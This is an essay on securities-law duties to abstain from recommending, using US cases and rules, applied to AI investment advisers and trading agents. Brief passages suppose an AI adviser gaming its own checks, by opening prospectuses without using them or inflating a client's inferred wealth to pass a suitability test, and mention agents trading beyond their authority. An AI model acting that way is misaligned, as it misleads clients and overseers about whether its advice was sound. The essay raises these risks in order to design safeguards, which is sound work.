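# When an AI Adviser Must Recommend Nothing: Lessons from Securities Law

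## What it means for an adviser to recommend nothing

Securities law governs the sale of stocks, bonds, funds and similar investments, and much of it concerns advice. In the United States, Britain and the European Union, a firm that advises members of the public on investments must learn about the client, understand the product and recommend only what suits that client. If nothing on offer is suitable, or the firm does not know enough to tell, it must recommend nothing. The same problem now arises for language models, which have begun to advise on investments and place trades.

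Suppose a 68-year-old woman has $30,000 in a savings account and will need all of it in nine months to repair her roof. She consults an adviser whose firm sells three products. The first is a seven-year bond with no ready market, so a holder who wants to sell early may not find a buyer. The second is a leveraged fund, which uses borrowing or derivatives to multiply the market's gains and losses. The third is a variable annuity, an insurance contract that includes an investment account and has a surrender charge for withdrawals in the early years.

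The adviser can rank these products. If the annuity's surrender charge is 7 percent in the first year, it would return about $27,900, before any gain or loss on its investments. If the leveraged fund doubles the market's moves, a 20 percent fall in the market would cost her roughly $12,000. The bond might produce no cash by the time she has to pay the roofer. The annuity ranks first, but recommending it would still be wrong, because she already has the money for the roofer and the annuity would probably leave her short.

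A ranking only compares the options with one another, but the adviser's duty sets a minimum that even the top-ranked option must meet. The three products are the adviser's option set. Her savings account is the status quo, what she has if nobody recommends anything. Abstention means declining to recommend any of the three.

### When talk becomes a recommendation

American rules on advice apply once the adviser makes a recommendation, a term regulators have deliberately left without a fixed definition. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, chose a test of facts and circumstances in *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), the release that introduced the main American rule on advice to the public. Under this test, regulators consider whether a communication "reasonably could be viewed as a 'call to action'" and whether it would reasonably influence an investor to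 trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely the speaker tailors the message to one customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation.

In the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* (2020), the Commission's staff describe a broker at a dinner party who mentions helping a mutual friend save for college, hands over a business card and suggests a call on Monday. This is not a recommendation, because the broker hasn't urged the listener to open an account or buy anything. The rule also doesn't cover general education, so the adviser can explain to the woman with the roof what a surrender charge is. If he adds that at her age he would choose the annuity, he has very probably recommended it, and she cannot waive the protection the rule then gives her.

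A broker who tells a client to hold a security she already owns has also made a recommendation. Under the 2019 rule, a broker who has agreed to monitor an account implicitly recommends holding whenever a review ends without a change. So an adviser who turns down all three products and then tells the woman to leave her money where it is has done more than abstain. The rule may not cover that advice, since cash in a bank is not a security. It would if her $30,000 were in a stock fund, and the advice might then be poor, with the roofer due in nine months.

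A broker can recommend a trade without speaking. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under the Commission's oversight, says in its guidance that a broker who trades for a customer without telling her has implicitly recommended the trade. But the 2019 rule does not cover trades that a customer chooses for herself, and it does not require a broker to refuse an order that goes against the broker's advice. Carrying out a customer's order without advice or a suitability check is called execution-only service, and the woman could use it to buy the leveraged fund the same afternoon.

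### Knowing the customer

The earliest duty comes from FINRA's *2090. Know Your Customer*. It requires every member firm to use reasonable diligence, when it opens an account and for as long as it maintains it, to know and retain the "essential facts" about every customer, whether an individual or an institution. These are the facts the firm needs to service the account, follow any special instructions, understand who has authority to act for the customer, and comply with the law. The duty applies whether or not the broker has recommended anything, as a summary on the legal news site JD Supra points out. In the woman's case, the firm would have to know, for instance, whether her son may give orders on her account.

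Giving advice requires a fuller inquiry, which produces the client profile. FINRA and the Commission list the same items for this profile: age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, investment objectives, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs, risk tolerance, and anything else the client discloses in connection with the recommendation.

Three of those items matter most in the roof case. FINRA's guidance explains time horizon as the months, years or decades a customer expects to invest to reach a goal, and hers is nine months. Liquidity needs are the extent to which she wants or has to turn an investment into cash quickly, without a significant loss or penalty, and she needs to be able to do that with all of the money. Risk tolerance is both the ability and the willingness to lose money in exchange for a chance of higher returns. She may enjoy a gamble and still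 be unable to afford one with the roof money.

Asking the customer is ordinarily enough diligence, and the broker may generally rely on her answers. He cannot safely do so when the questions were confusing, when she shows clear signs of diminished capacity, or when some other red flag suggests that the information is wrong. If she ticks both "long-term growth" and "need the money within a year", the firm has to clear up what she means. If she refuses to answer, the broker cannot fill the gap with an assumption, but he may still recommend something if the rest of her profile gives him a reasonable basis. Whether it does depends largely on which fact is missing. An adviser can probably recommend an insured deposit without a list of her other investments, but he can hardly recommend a seven-year bond without knowing the date of the roof repair.

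### From suitability to best interest

The older American standard for the recommendation itself is suitability, which FINRA's *2111. Suitability* divides into three parts.

Reasonable-basis suitability requires the broker to understand a product's risks and rewards and to have grounds to believe that it suits at least some investors. A broker who recommends a product he does not understand breaks the rule, even if the product is good. Customer-specific suitability requires the recommendation to suit the particular client, based on her profile. The seven-year bond might easily meet the first requirement, since many people can lock money away for seven years, but it fails the second once the adviser learns about the roof.

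Quantitative suitability concerns a series of trades, each of which may look fine alone. Suppose the adviser moved the woman's money into a different short-term bond fund every month, at a cost of 1 percent each time. After nine trades she would have lost about $2,600 to charges. FINRA has no single test for excessive trading, but it looks at the turnover rate (how fast the broker replaces what the account holds), the ratio of costs to the account's value, and a pattern of buying and selling the same investments in quick succession.

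Rule 2111, FINRA's suitability rule, no longer covers the woman. Since June 30, 2020, brokers' recommendations to people like her have come under Regulation Best Interest, which has no exception for the rich. Rule 2111 now applies only to pension funds and other institutions, and to clients such as small business owners and charitable trusts who will not use the advice mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Institutions get somewhat less protection under Rule 2111 than she does under the regulation, because a broker meets the customer-specific part of the rule if the institution can evaluate the risks independently and affirms that it is using its own judgment.

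The current text, in the eCFR's *Regulation best interest* (the eCFR is the government's online code of federal regulations), requires brokers, dealers and the people who work for them to act in the retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation, without placing their own interest ahead of hers. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 23-20* spells out that a firm satisfies this general duty only by meeting four component obligations:

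- **Disclosure.** The customer must receive, in writing and no later than the recommendation, the material facts about fees, services, conflicts of interest and any limits on what the firm may recommend.
- **Care.** This obligation restates the three parts of Rule 2111 with "best interest" in place of "suitable", and adds cost to the things the broker must weigh.
- **Conflict of interest.** The firm needs written policies that identify conflicts and then disclose, reduce or remove them. It must abolish sales contests and quotas tied to particular securities over a limited period.
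- **Compliance.** The firm must also maintain and enforce written policies designed to achieve compliance with the whole regulation.

Abstention falls mainly under the care obligation of Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC later enforced against the brokerage Western International Securities. Investment advisers, who register separately from brokers and typically charge for continuing advice, owe a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. In the *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations, SEC staff take the view that the two standards generally lead to substantially similar responsibilities towards retail investors.

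### Three grounds for abstention

Under Rule 2111 and Regulation Best Interest, an adviser may recommend a product only if he has a reasonable belief about the product and its fit with the client. Neither American rule explicitly orders him to recommend nothing, though European law has a sentence that comes close. But the condition implies that he may not recommend a product when he cannot form that belief. He can fail to form it in three ways.

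The adviser may know too little about the client. Suppose the woman says that she is 68 and has $30,000, but never mentions the roof. An adviser who assumes that people her age want retirement income would find the annuity attractive. The staff bulletin advises firms in this position to "generally decline" to make recommendations until they have the necessary information.

An adviser may know too little about the product. Suppose he has a client's full profile but has read only the brochure for a leveraged fund, which describes it as a short-term product. The client has a short-term need, so the fund seems suitable. But many such funds aim to multiply the market's return over a single day, and the SEC regards them as trading tools for sophisticated investors. Talking longer with the client would not reveal his mistake. He also cannot rely on his firm's approved list, because SEC staff expect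 each professional to understand the investment personally. In June 2022, UBS Financial Services settled a case in which the SEC found that some of its advisers had not sufficiently understood the downside risk of a complex options strategy they recommended.

Or he may know enough about both to see that no option fits, as in the original example. The 2019 release says that if every alternative a broker has considered is inconsistent with the customer's profile, he cannot reasonably believe that the best of them is in her best interest, even if his menu is limited. The staff bulletin likewise says that an adviser cannot meet his obligations by recommending the "most appropriate" product on a short list. The bulletin has no legal force of its own, but on this point it repeats what the Commission wrote when it adopted the rule.

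On the first two grounds, the adviser knows too little, and more work may fix that. He asks the client another question, or reads the prospectus, and may then be able to recommend something. On the third ground, there is nothing left to find out. Further questions waste the woman's time, and they can do harm if the adviser keeps asking whether the roof could wait and stops only when her answer lets him sell the bond. Her circumstances may change, though. If her son offers to pay the roofer, the adviser has a new profile to work from and can reconsider.

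She also needs to know why the adviser is recommending nothing. If he can't say yet what would suit her, she can come back with more information. If nothing his firm sells suits her, she should keep her money in the bank or look elsewhere. An adviser who confuses the two could over-refuse, turning away a client he might have served well after one more question.

An adviser usually needs to know less to reject a product than to recommend one. The nine-month deadline is enough to rule out the seven-year bond, so he need not ask about her tax status first. To recommend something, he would need much more of her profile. If the duty is written as a procedure, requiring him to complete the whole questionnaire before saying no would delay some easy refusals for no benefit.

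Adding "leave the money where it is" to the list and ranking it with the other options works in the roof case, where the savings account comes first and the woman keeps her $30,000. But it does little for an adviser who has not heard about the roof or does not understand the fund, since he would rank four options as badly as three.

### Why the question arises for language models

When a user asks a language model which of three products is best, the obvious reply is to name one. Training a model to be helpful can encourage that reply, and the surrounding software may allow no other. If a developer requires the answer to be A, B or C, the model cannot return "none" without breaking the format. Experiments are needed to measure how often models choose a product when they should abstain, but the roof case shows why a good ranking is not evidence of good advice.

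The stakes have risen because models can now act on their choices. *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (The News International, 2026) describes a service from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, launched in June 2026, that lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade from a user's account within limits the user sets. It also reports a warning from FINRA that trading agents can act beyond their authority. In August, the German broker Scalable Capital was introducing a service that lets customers trade, analyse their portfolios and set up savings plans with a few prompts, according to *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026). A month later, the American broker Robinhood introduced agents for millions of customers, who can choose between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts,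 2026).

A limit on an agent's authority does not determine whether a purchase suits the client. If the woman with the roof capped her agent at $30,000, it could put the whole sum into the leveraged fund without exceeding the cap. Much also depends on her instructions. Telling the agent to buy a named fund resembles a customer's own order to a broker, but telling it to put the money somewhere sensible leaves the choice to the agent. If the agent then simply trades, the closest human comparison is a broker who trades without telling his client, and FINRA treats that broker as having made a recommendation.

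## Hanly and Kaufman: recommending without adequate grounds

The American rule against recommending a product the adviser does not understand owes much to a fraud case, *Hanly v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1969). Five salesmen had sold shares in U.S. Sonics Corporation, a maker of electronic parts, in 1962 and 1963. The SEC barred four of them from working for any broker and barred the fifth for 60 days. The salesmen asked the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, to overturn the penalties.

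### What the salesmen said and knew

Sonics had lost money since its founding in 1958 and was insolvent throughout the period of the sales. Its prospects depended on a ceramic filter for radio circuits. It could not raise the capital to make the filter, so it tried to license the design. Three foreign companies made initial payments totaling $100,000, but no American company signed. Talks with General Instrument ended in March 1963 and talks with Texas Instruments in June. Prospective customers tested the filter with poor results, and by the end of December Sonics was bankrupt.

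Arthur Gladstone, who co-managed a brokerage branch in Forest Hills, New York, heard about Sonics from a sales manager he knew from his previous job. His main document was a 14-page report that named no source and contained no financial statements. He also met the company's president, who confirmed most of it. Gladstone knew that Sonics had never had a profitable year, but he told customers that it was already earning $1 a share. He also told them that the stock would double or triple, that it would "make Xerox look like a standstill" and that Value Line, an investment research firm, had written the report.

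Mortimer Hanly, who managed another branch, told a customer that Sonics had an invention that would rock the world. She instructed him to limit the loss on her $3,000 investment to $300. He did not, and when she complained he backdated a sell order.

The court upheld every penalty, although the salesmen argued that they had made, at worst, optimistic predictions in good faith. That argument is not absurd for some of them. Charles Fehr had bought the stock for himself and a relative, and Steven Paras stood to earn almost nothing in commission. When the hearing examiner asked Paras why he had bothered, he said he hoped his customers would make money and refer others to him. But Fehr had the company's exact 1962 figures from its president, and he recommended the stock without mentioning four straight years of losses or the insolvency.

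### Why a recommendation implies a basis

Sonics stock traded over the counter, outside the exchanges, and buyers could not readily check what a salesman told them. The judges reasoned that a securities dealer who gives an opinion in those conditions "implicitly represents he has an adequate basis" for it. The customer assumes that the recommendation rests on a reasonable investigation. If nobody has investigated, the recommendation misleads her, even if the salesman calls it only his opinion. Lawyers call this the shingle theory, after the sign a tradesman hangs outside his door. Under the theory, a broker promises to deal fairly by opening for business.

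The Second Circuit derived a duty to investigate from that implied promise. A salesman must analyse sales literature instead of repeating it, and he may not rely blindly on the company whose stock he is selling. How much he must check varies from case to case, but he must check more when the company is small and young. The customer's sophistication does not lower the standard. The SEC did not have to prove that the salesmen intended to defraud anyone or that the customers relied on what they heard, although an investor suing for damages might have to prove more.

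The court added a second duty. A salesman who lacks essential information about a security should disclose that, along with the risks that follow from his ignorance. This duty is hard to reconcile with the ban on recommending without an adequate basis. If Gladstone had told his customers that the report he was relying on contained no accounts, could he then have recommended Sonics? The more plausible reading is that a salesman can disclose gaps in an otherwise adequate basis, but that some gaps are too large for any recommendation. The judges did not say how large, and they hardly needed to, since these salesmen knew the bad news and hid it.

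A year later, in *Hiller v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the same court rejected Hiller's argument that the issue was whether his firm had reasonable grounds to believe its statements about a stock were untrue or misleading. The judges said he had misunderstood a broker's responsibility. He needed an adequate basis for his opinion, and having heard nothing bad about a stock does not provide one.

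### A strategy that could not win

Twenty years after Hanly, in a case that depended on arithmetic, the SEC (1989) upheld penalties against Frederick Kaufman, the general partner of a brokerage in Alexandria, Virginia. The National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, had fined him and his firm $5,000, suspended him for 45 days and barred him from later serving as a principal, a supervisory role.

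Kaufman's strategy combined a covered call with borrowing. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, until a set date. In a covered call, an investor who owns the share sells a call on it and keeps the fee, or premium, but gives up any rise above the strike price. Kaufman's customers sold calls and used the premiums and their own money to buy the underlying stock on margin, meaning partly with a loan from the broker.

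A guide from the Chicago Board Options Exchange describes covered calls as common in retirement accounts and as better than simply owning the stock when markets are stable. For simplicity, its examples leave out commissions and other transaction costs. The SEC's Options Study (1978) had found the same omission in worksheets for options trades, where it made returns look better than they were. Some worksheets also showed only the most profitable outcomes. The study found none that left out an expected dividend, which would have made the trade look worse.

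Suppose a customer has $5,000 and the stock costs $50. A one-month call with a strike price of $50 sells for $1 a share. The broker charges 75 cents a share to buy and the same again to sell, plus $20 for each option contract, which covers 100 shares. A margin loan costs 1 percent for the month. Under Kaufman's strategy the customer sells two contracts for $200, borrows $4,800 and buys 200 shares. Her results after a month, compared with two plain purchases of the stock, would be:

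| Share price after a month | 100 shares for cash | 200 shares on margin | 200 shares on margin, calls sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | −$1,150 | −$2,350 | −$2,188 |
| $50 | −$150 | −$350 | −$188 |
| $60 | +$850 | +$1,650 | −$188 |

She takes in $200 and pays $388: $300 in commissions on the shares, $40 on the options and $48 in interest. So she starts $188 behind. If the price rises, the option buyer takes her shares at $50 and she gains nothing. If it falls, she loses on 200 shares. The cash purchase does better at every price in the table and every price in between.

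Borrowing also makes the covered call itself worse. The second hundred shares, which she buys with the loan, bring in a $100 premium but cost $218 in commissions and interest. She would be at least $118 better off selling one call on the hundred shares she could pay for without borrowing.

These results depend on the costs. If the calls sold for $2 a share, the strategy would make $14 with the price unchanged, while the cash buyer would lose $150. A broker therefore has to include his own charges in the calculation to tell whether the strategy is any good, because a description of it is not enough. When the SEC included transaction costs, it found Kaufman's version always inferior to buying the stock outright, either for cash or on margin.

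This is why the customers' circumstances did not matter. A cautious client and a reckless one may disagree about whether to risk $1,000 for the chance of gaining $1,000, but neither has any reason to choose a trade that, at every price, leaves her with less money than a simpler one would.

### Suitable for someone, suitable for this customer

*In the Matter of the Application of Michael Frederick Siegel* (SEC, 2008) cites Kaufman in explaining that reasonable-basis suitability comes before customer-specific suitability. A broker who fundamentally fails to understand what he is recommending can break the rule "regardless of the investor's wealth, willingness to bear risk, age" or other characteristics.

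Michael Siegel had more than seventeen years' experience, gave investment advice on radio and television, and later wrote a book called *Investing for Cowards*. In late 1997 he told two couples about a start-up that planned to sell an odour remover called Nok-Out to pig and poultry farmers. He gave one couple a sample for their cat's litter box. That couple invested $300,300, and the other invested $100,000.

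The papers Siegel handed over gave no interest rate for the couples' loans to the company. One document in the first couple's set described a 120-day loan and another a 365-day loan. Siegel had not read any of the papers. At his hearing he conceded that their defects made the investment unsuitable for the couples or anyone else. The SEC upheld a $10,000 fine and a six-month suspension for the unsuitable recommendations, and a $20,000 fine and another six months for selling the investments without telling his firm. Because the recommendation was already unsuitable, the SEC never considered whether the investment fitted the couples' circumstances.

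The SEC also wrote that Siegel would have had no reasonable basis even if he had read the documents. They lacked the essential terms, and he had no other source for them. He would have had to abstain until the company produced proper terms.

### Funds that start again every morning

Kaufman's strategy was bad for everyone. A product that is good for some people can also fail the reasonable-basis test if the firm recommending it has not worked out who they are. In May 2012 FINRA sanctioned four large firms over leveraged and inverse exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like stocks. An inverse fund aims to deliver the opposite of an index's return. Many funds of both kinds reset daily, which changes the return for an investor who holds them longer than a day.

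Suppose an index falls 10 percent on Monday, from 100 to 90, then rises 11.1 percent on Tuesday, back to 100. An investor with $100 in a fund that doubles the index's daily move loses 20 percent on Monday, leaving her with $80. On Tuesday she gains 22.2 percent and ends with $97.78, so she has lost $2.22 even though the index is back where it started. An investor with $100 in an inverse fund, which moves opposite to the index each day, would have $110 on Monday night and, after losing 11.1 percent on Tuesday, also $97.78.

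The loss comes from the daily reset. The doubling fund begins with $200 of exposure to the index for every $100 of investors' money. After Monday's fall, the exposure is worth $180 and the investors' share is worth $80. The fund needs only $160 of exposure to be at double again for Tuesday, so its managers sell $20 worth at the low price. The recovery then earns investors $17.78 instead of the $20 they lost.

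Compounding can also help. If the index rose 10 percent on both days, it would gain 21 percent and the doubling fund 44 percent. But in a market that swings without rising or falling overall, small losses add up. If the index fell 2 percent one day and recovered the next, and repeated this for a year of trading, the doubling fund would end about 10 percent down before fees.

FINRA found that between January 2008 and June 2009 the firms had not done adequate due diligence on the funds' risks and features, including the effect of the daily reset over longer holding periods in volatile markets. They therefore had no reasonable basis for recommending the funds to retail customers. They settled without admitting or denying the charges and paid:

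| Firm | Fine | Restitution to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | $2.1 million | $641,489 |
| Citigroup | $2 million | $146,431 |
| Morgan Stanley | $1.75 million | $604,584 |
| UBS | $1.5 million | $431,488 |

According to InvestmentNews' *Four firms to pay $9M for selling too-risky ETFs* (2012), the firms sold $27 billion of these funds in 18 months. The fines and restitution totaled about 34 cents per $1,000 of sales.

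FINRA separately found that the firms' brokers had recommended the funds to some customers with conservative aims. Unlike that finding, the finding about due diligence does not depend on who the customers were, and it would stand even if every buyer had been eager to take risks.

### What this ground requires of an AI adviser

A developer who writes this duty for an AI adviser can therefore test the adviser's knowledge of a product before any client appears. If the adviser fails, it must not recommend the product, however rich, experienced or eager to buy a client may be. The SEC did not excuse Siegel when he claimed that one of his clients had insisted on investing.

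A language model's knowledge of a product is harder to define. A model can often explain a daily reset correctly because its training text contained many explanations of it. But the duty in Hanly concerns the particular security, including details such as the company's accounts or the fund's charges. A model that recommends a fund from memory, and cannot identify the source of its information or tell whether it is still correct, is in much the same position as Gladstone with his anonymous report.

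A specification could require the model to open the current prospectus before it recommends a fund, and an auditor could check whether it had. That rule would have stopped Siegel until he had read the papers, but it would not have stopped Kaufman, who could have read every document about options and still not added up his own commissions. It also would not stop a model that describes the daily reset accurately and then recommends the fund to someone who plans to hold it for nine months. The adviser has to use what it knows about the product when it decides what to recommend, so a test needs cases where the right answer depends on using that knowledge.

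### How much is adequate?

"Adequate basis" works well as a threshold when an adviser has almost no grounds for a recommendation. An adviser who has not read the documents, or has only the seller's word, fails it by any sensible standard. FINRA (2018) ruled against a broker who sold customers an investment in a friend's company without doing any due diligence. He had relied on what the friend told him, and the friend had given him more than $100,000 as a "loan" and then forgiven it. FINRA concluded that he had no reasonable basis for thinking the investment suitable for anyone.

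Beyond the clearest cases, it is harder to tell whether a firm has investigated enough. FINRA's *Obligation of Broker-Dealers to Conduct Reasonable Investigations in Regulation D Offerings*, a notice on private share sales, describes practices that some firms have adopted to help them meet the duty. A firm can copy those practices without learning how much is required. Securities lawyers have complained about similar vagueness in a related duty, the "reasonable inquiry" that brokers must make before they help customers sell unregistered shares. JD Supra's *What Does It Take to Make the SEC Happy* discusses a $1 million settlement with two brokers whose procedures had at times looked quite thorough. It finds many suggestions in the settlement about what worried the SEC, but no answers.

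One reason to leave the standard open is that precise rules can be easier to evade. *Are Existing Stock Broker Standards Sufficient* (Hazen, 2010) notes that judges have long argued that a precise definition of fraud would show the crafty how to avoid it. Hazen grants that detailed rules give people fair warning and make enforcement more even, and he concludes that American broker regulation strikes a good balance between rules and principles. Evasion is a concern for AI too, since a model trained to satisfy a checklist might learn to open every prospectus and ignore its contents. Yet a developer cannot test a model against the word "adequate" alone, so someone has to decide which facts about a product the model must have, and for which products.

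Regulators make that decision after the event, so hindsight can influence it. In principle, though, they judge the basis a broker had on the day he made the recommendation. In Hanly, the SEC gave little weight to whether customers had lost money, so a lucky result did not excuse a salesman who had no basis. By the same logic, a broker who investigated properly should not be penalized if the stock then collapses.

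The duty to disclose "reasonably ascertainable" facts is difficult to judge in hindsight. Suppose an adviser reads a company's prospectus, its audited accounts and two analysts' reports, but misses a lawsuit in another state. Nobody will ask about the lawsuit if the company thrives, but if the lawsuit ruins it, the court filing will look like the first thing he should have checked. Customers' losses may have similarly drawn attention to the leveraged funds. In a calm market, the daily reset would have cost customers little, and the same poor diligence might have gone unnoticed.

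A developer testing an AI adviser can avoid some of this by settling the list of required facts in advance and grading the model's recommendations before anyone knows how the investments turn out.

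## Western International Securities: knowing the customer under US best-interest rules

Kaufman's option strategy suited nobody, so the SEC could condemn it without asking who had bought it. Most risky products suit some investors and not others, so a broker who sells them has to know which kind of investor each customer is. The first federal lawsuit to enforce Regulation Best Interest concerned both that duty and the duty to understand the product. In June 2022 the SEC (2022) sued Western International Securities, a brokerage in Pasadena, California, and five of its brokers. Between July 2020 and April 2021, Western had sold $13.3 million of "L Bonds", debt issued by GWG Holdings.

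### What Western sold, and to whom

GWG used to buy life insurance policies from their owners, pay the premiums and collect the benefit when the insured person died. A series of deals in 2018 and 2019 put the managers of another company, Beneficient, in control of GWG, according to *SEC Files First Enforcement Action Alleging Violations of Best Interest Rule’s Care* (2022), a summary of the lawsuit by the law firm Ropes & Gray. GWG then stopped buying policies and began providing cash to people who held investments they could not easily sell.

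The new business was riskier. In 2019 GWG lost $79.6 million from operations, which used $142.8 million in cash, according to SEC figures in ThinkAdvisor's *In First Reg BI Action, SEC Hits BD Over Sales* (2022). The company covered the gap mainly by borrowing, partly through L Bonds, so people who bought the bonds were lending to a company that needed more loans to keep going. GWG filed for bankruptcy in April 2022.

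GWG's offering documents for the 2020 bonds warned that they were high-risk, possibly speculative, and suitable only for people with substantial financial resources and no need for liquidity. Barton and Heavey (2022) point out in *Regulation Best Interest sees its first enforcement action* that no agency had rated the bonds and that holders had no market to sell them in.

The SEC alleged that many of Western's bond buyers lived on fixed incomes. It identified at least seven customers to whom the brokers had recommended the bonds without a reasonable basis. Their profiles recorded moderate or moderate-conservative risk tolerance, goals other than speculation, little investment experience or little wealth they could quickly turn into cash. Some were retired and wanted to preserve their capital.

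Western therefore already had most of the facts that counted against the sale. The customers' forms listed their objectives, risk profile, investing knowledge and net worth, and the share of that net worth going into the bond. *SEC’s First Reg BI Lawsuit Takes Strong Position on Individual Liability*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, reports that a supervisor reviewed and signed the forms. If the allegations are right, asking more questions would not have protected most of these customers, because the brokers didn't act on the answers they already had.

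The brokers allegedly knew less about the bond. Some did not know that GWG had changed its business, whether it made a profit or what assets backed the debt, and some thought the bonds relatively safe. Their information came from GWG and its sales representatives. Western's chief compliance officer had investigated GWG shortly before the 2020 issue but had not shared the results with the brokers or their supervisors. All five brokers had taken a training course on L Bonds, but four had taken it for an earlier issue. A language model that answers from memory could also rely on outdated information, because the bonds had kept the same name.

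The SEC also accused the firm of violating its compliance obligation. It alleged that Western had copied much of its written policy from the SEC's guide for small firms and had set no minimum net worth or other test for buyers of L Bonds.

### How the case ended

Western said it believed it had complied with the rule, and it fought the case for two years. The defendants argued, among other things, that the rule was too vague to give them fair notice of what it required. The Texas Lawbook reports that the court refused the SEC's request to strike out those defences. The parties settled before the court ruled on them.

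The defendants settled without admitting or denying the allegations, the SEC (2024) announced on July 31, 2024. The brokers agreed to give up their commissions on the bonds, with interest, and to pay penalties of $12,500 each. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Western International Securities, Inc*, from August 28, orders Western to give up $34,468 in profits and pay $2,000.63 in interest and a $160,000 penalty. It also forbids future violations of the best-interest rule. The six defendants together agreed to pay over $327,000, according to freewritings.law. The SEC had alleged that the firm took in about $187,000 from the sales and each broker between $5,400 and $32,500, InvestmentNews reported.

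Western waived findings of fact and conclusions of law, so the judge never decided whether any of the seven customers should have owned the bond. The case is good evidence of how the SEC reads Regulation Best Interest, but not of how a court would. It also provides little evidence of what the regulation adds to the older suitability standard. Ropes & Gray thought a regulator might have brought a similar case under that standard, and Brian Rubin, a securities lawyer quoted by ThinkAdvisor, mostly agreed.

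### The care obligation, step by step

The SEC staff's April 2023 bulletin on care obligations gives the fullest account of what a broker should do. In outline, the broker has to understand the product, build the client's profile and compare the alternatives before deciding whether the recommendation is in the client's best interest.

Suppose a retired man has $120,000 in savings and wants more income from it. His broker is considering an unrated company bond that pays 7 percent a year, while an insured deposit pays 2 percent. On $50,000, the bond would pay $2,500 a year more than the deposit. If the company failed within the year, paid no interest and left bondholders with 30 cents on the dollar, he would lose $35,000.

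**Understanding the product.** On those figures, the bond earns more than the deposit on average only if the company's chance of failing during the year is below about 6.5 percent. A broker who does not know whether the company makes a profit, or what backs its debt, cannot tell whether the chance is that low. The staff also expect him to know what it would cost to get out early and how the investment would probably perform in a bad market.

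Suppose the broker investigates and puts the chance of failure at 3 percent. The bond then has the higher expected return, by about $1,345 a year. A client with $2 million might reasonably accept the risk. For the retired man, a $35,000 loss would take 29 percent of his savings, and he has no wages to replace it. For risky or complex products, the staff want "heightened scrutiny", which includes evidence that the client can withstand a larger loss. That evidence is not enough by itself, because a client who can withstand the loss may still have no good reason to risk it.

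**Comparing alternatives.** The text of the SEC rule does not use the word "alternatives", but in its 2019 release the Commission called considering them an "inherent aspect" of a best-interest recommendation and an important improvement on suitability. The staff want the broker to start comparing early, with a broad range of investments that could meet the client's aim, and to narrow that range while applying the client's profile. For the retired man, the range might include deposits, government bonds and diversified bond funds. If the broker instead starts with the 7 percent bond and looks for similar ones, that bond may compare well because the others are just as risky. The staff give a similar example of a broker who compares only the share classes of one mutual fund.

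A broker at a firm with thousands of products does not have to examine them all. The cheapest product is not automatically the right one, but a broker who recommends something more expensive or riskier than the alternatives needs a reason based on the particular client's circumstances.

The test for whether a broker had a reasonable belief is objective, and a broker can fail it through negligence alone. The firm's approval of a sale does not protect the broker. Western's supervisors had approved the purchases, but the SEC still sued the brokers. The law firm Perkins Coie thought this was aggressive because so much of the alleged failure was Western's.

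The order of the steps matters because a broker who chooses the bond before asking about the client's savings will tend to interpret the answers as reasons to recommend it.

### What counts as adequate inquiry

No American rule defines an adequate inquiry in a single sentence, but the rule, the 2019 release and the staff's guidance together support a definition. An inquiry is adequate for a particular recommendation when the adviser:

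- has the facts about the client that could change whether the product fits;
- has no reason to think that any of them is out of date;
- has resolved any contradictions among them; and
- can justify whatever he left out.

The staff's list of facts is a little longer than the regulation's and includes marital status, assets and debts. Debts matter a great deal for a bond the client cannot sell, because a client who owes money may need cash quickly.

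A broker must try to update a customer's profile when they know or have reason to believe that it has changed. SEC staff give marriage, divorce, retirement and the birth of a child as examples. Separate record-keeping rules require the broker to try to update the profile periodically, even without news of a change. An investment adviser who gives continuing advice has a heavier duty, and a change in tax law may be enough to require new questions. An AI adviser that remembers a user from last year is in a similar position, and should not treat "I'm working full time" as current if the user has since mentioned their own farewell party at work.

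An adviser who finds a contradiction in a client's profile should clear it up with the client, but brokers have sometimes resolved it by changing the form. The customers in three SEC decisions were Carol James, a part-time receptionist with two children (*In the Matter of the Application of Larry Ira Klein*, 1996); Ellen Azriel, a widowed hospital social worker (*In the Matter of the Application of Jack H. Stein*, 2003); and Yasmin Horvath, a 24-year-old student who had received about $436,000 in securities from a court settlement (*In the Matter of the Application of James B. Chase*, 2003).

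| Customer | What the broker had been told or could see | What he wrote on the form |
|---|---|---|
| James | Income of $12,000 | Income of $50,000–75,000 |
| Azriel | Income of $25,000, net worth of $100,000 | Income of $55,000, net worth of $150,000 |
| Horvath | Account worth about $309,000 | Liquid assets of $500,000, net worth of $800,000 |

Klein said he had "normalized" James's pay to $25,000 or $30,000 because her part-time work was temporary. There is some sense in this, since a person's income between jobs may not reflect her usual means. But the adjustment did not explain the rest of the gap, and she was supporting two children on her actual income of $12,000. He could have recorded both figures and the reason for the difference.

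Stein had put 43 percent of Azriel's account into speculative shares by the end of 1994. Early in 1995 he added "spec", for speculation, to her objectives by hand and raised the figures for her income and wealth, but a March form for her second account gave the old figures. Stein claimed that she had asked him to understate her wealth to hide it from the tax authorities. His estimates of her wealth ranged from $170,000 to $500,000 during the proceedings, and he had seen no evidence of the extra assets. The SEC held that he had to rely on the concrete information she had supplied rather than guess what else she might own.

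In all three cases, the change made the client look better able to bear the risk of what the broker was selling. An AI adviser that writes the client's profile and then checks its recommendation against that profile could pass the check the same way, by inferring slightly more wealth or appetite for risk than the client has expressed. A developer can guard against this by storing the client's own words separately from the model's inferences and recording when either changes.

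It is less clear how far an adviser must verify a client's answers when he sees no red flag. The SEC alleged that one of Western's brokers had relied on his client's word about her net worth, and Perkins Coie read this as suggesting a duty to check. The settlement did not resolve the question. Checking seems most reasonable when the client's eligibility to buy depends on the answer, as it did with net worth for a bond meant only for people with substantial resources.

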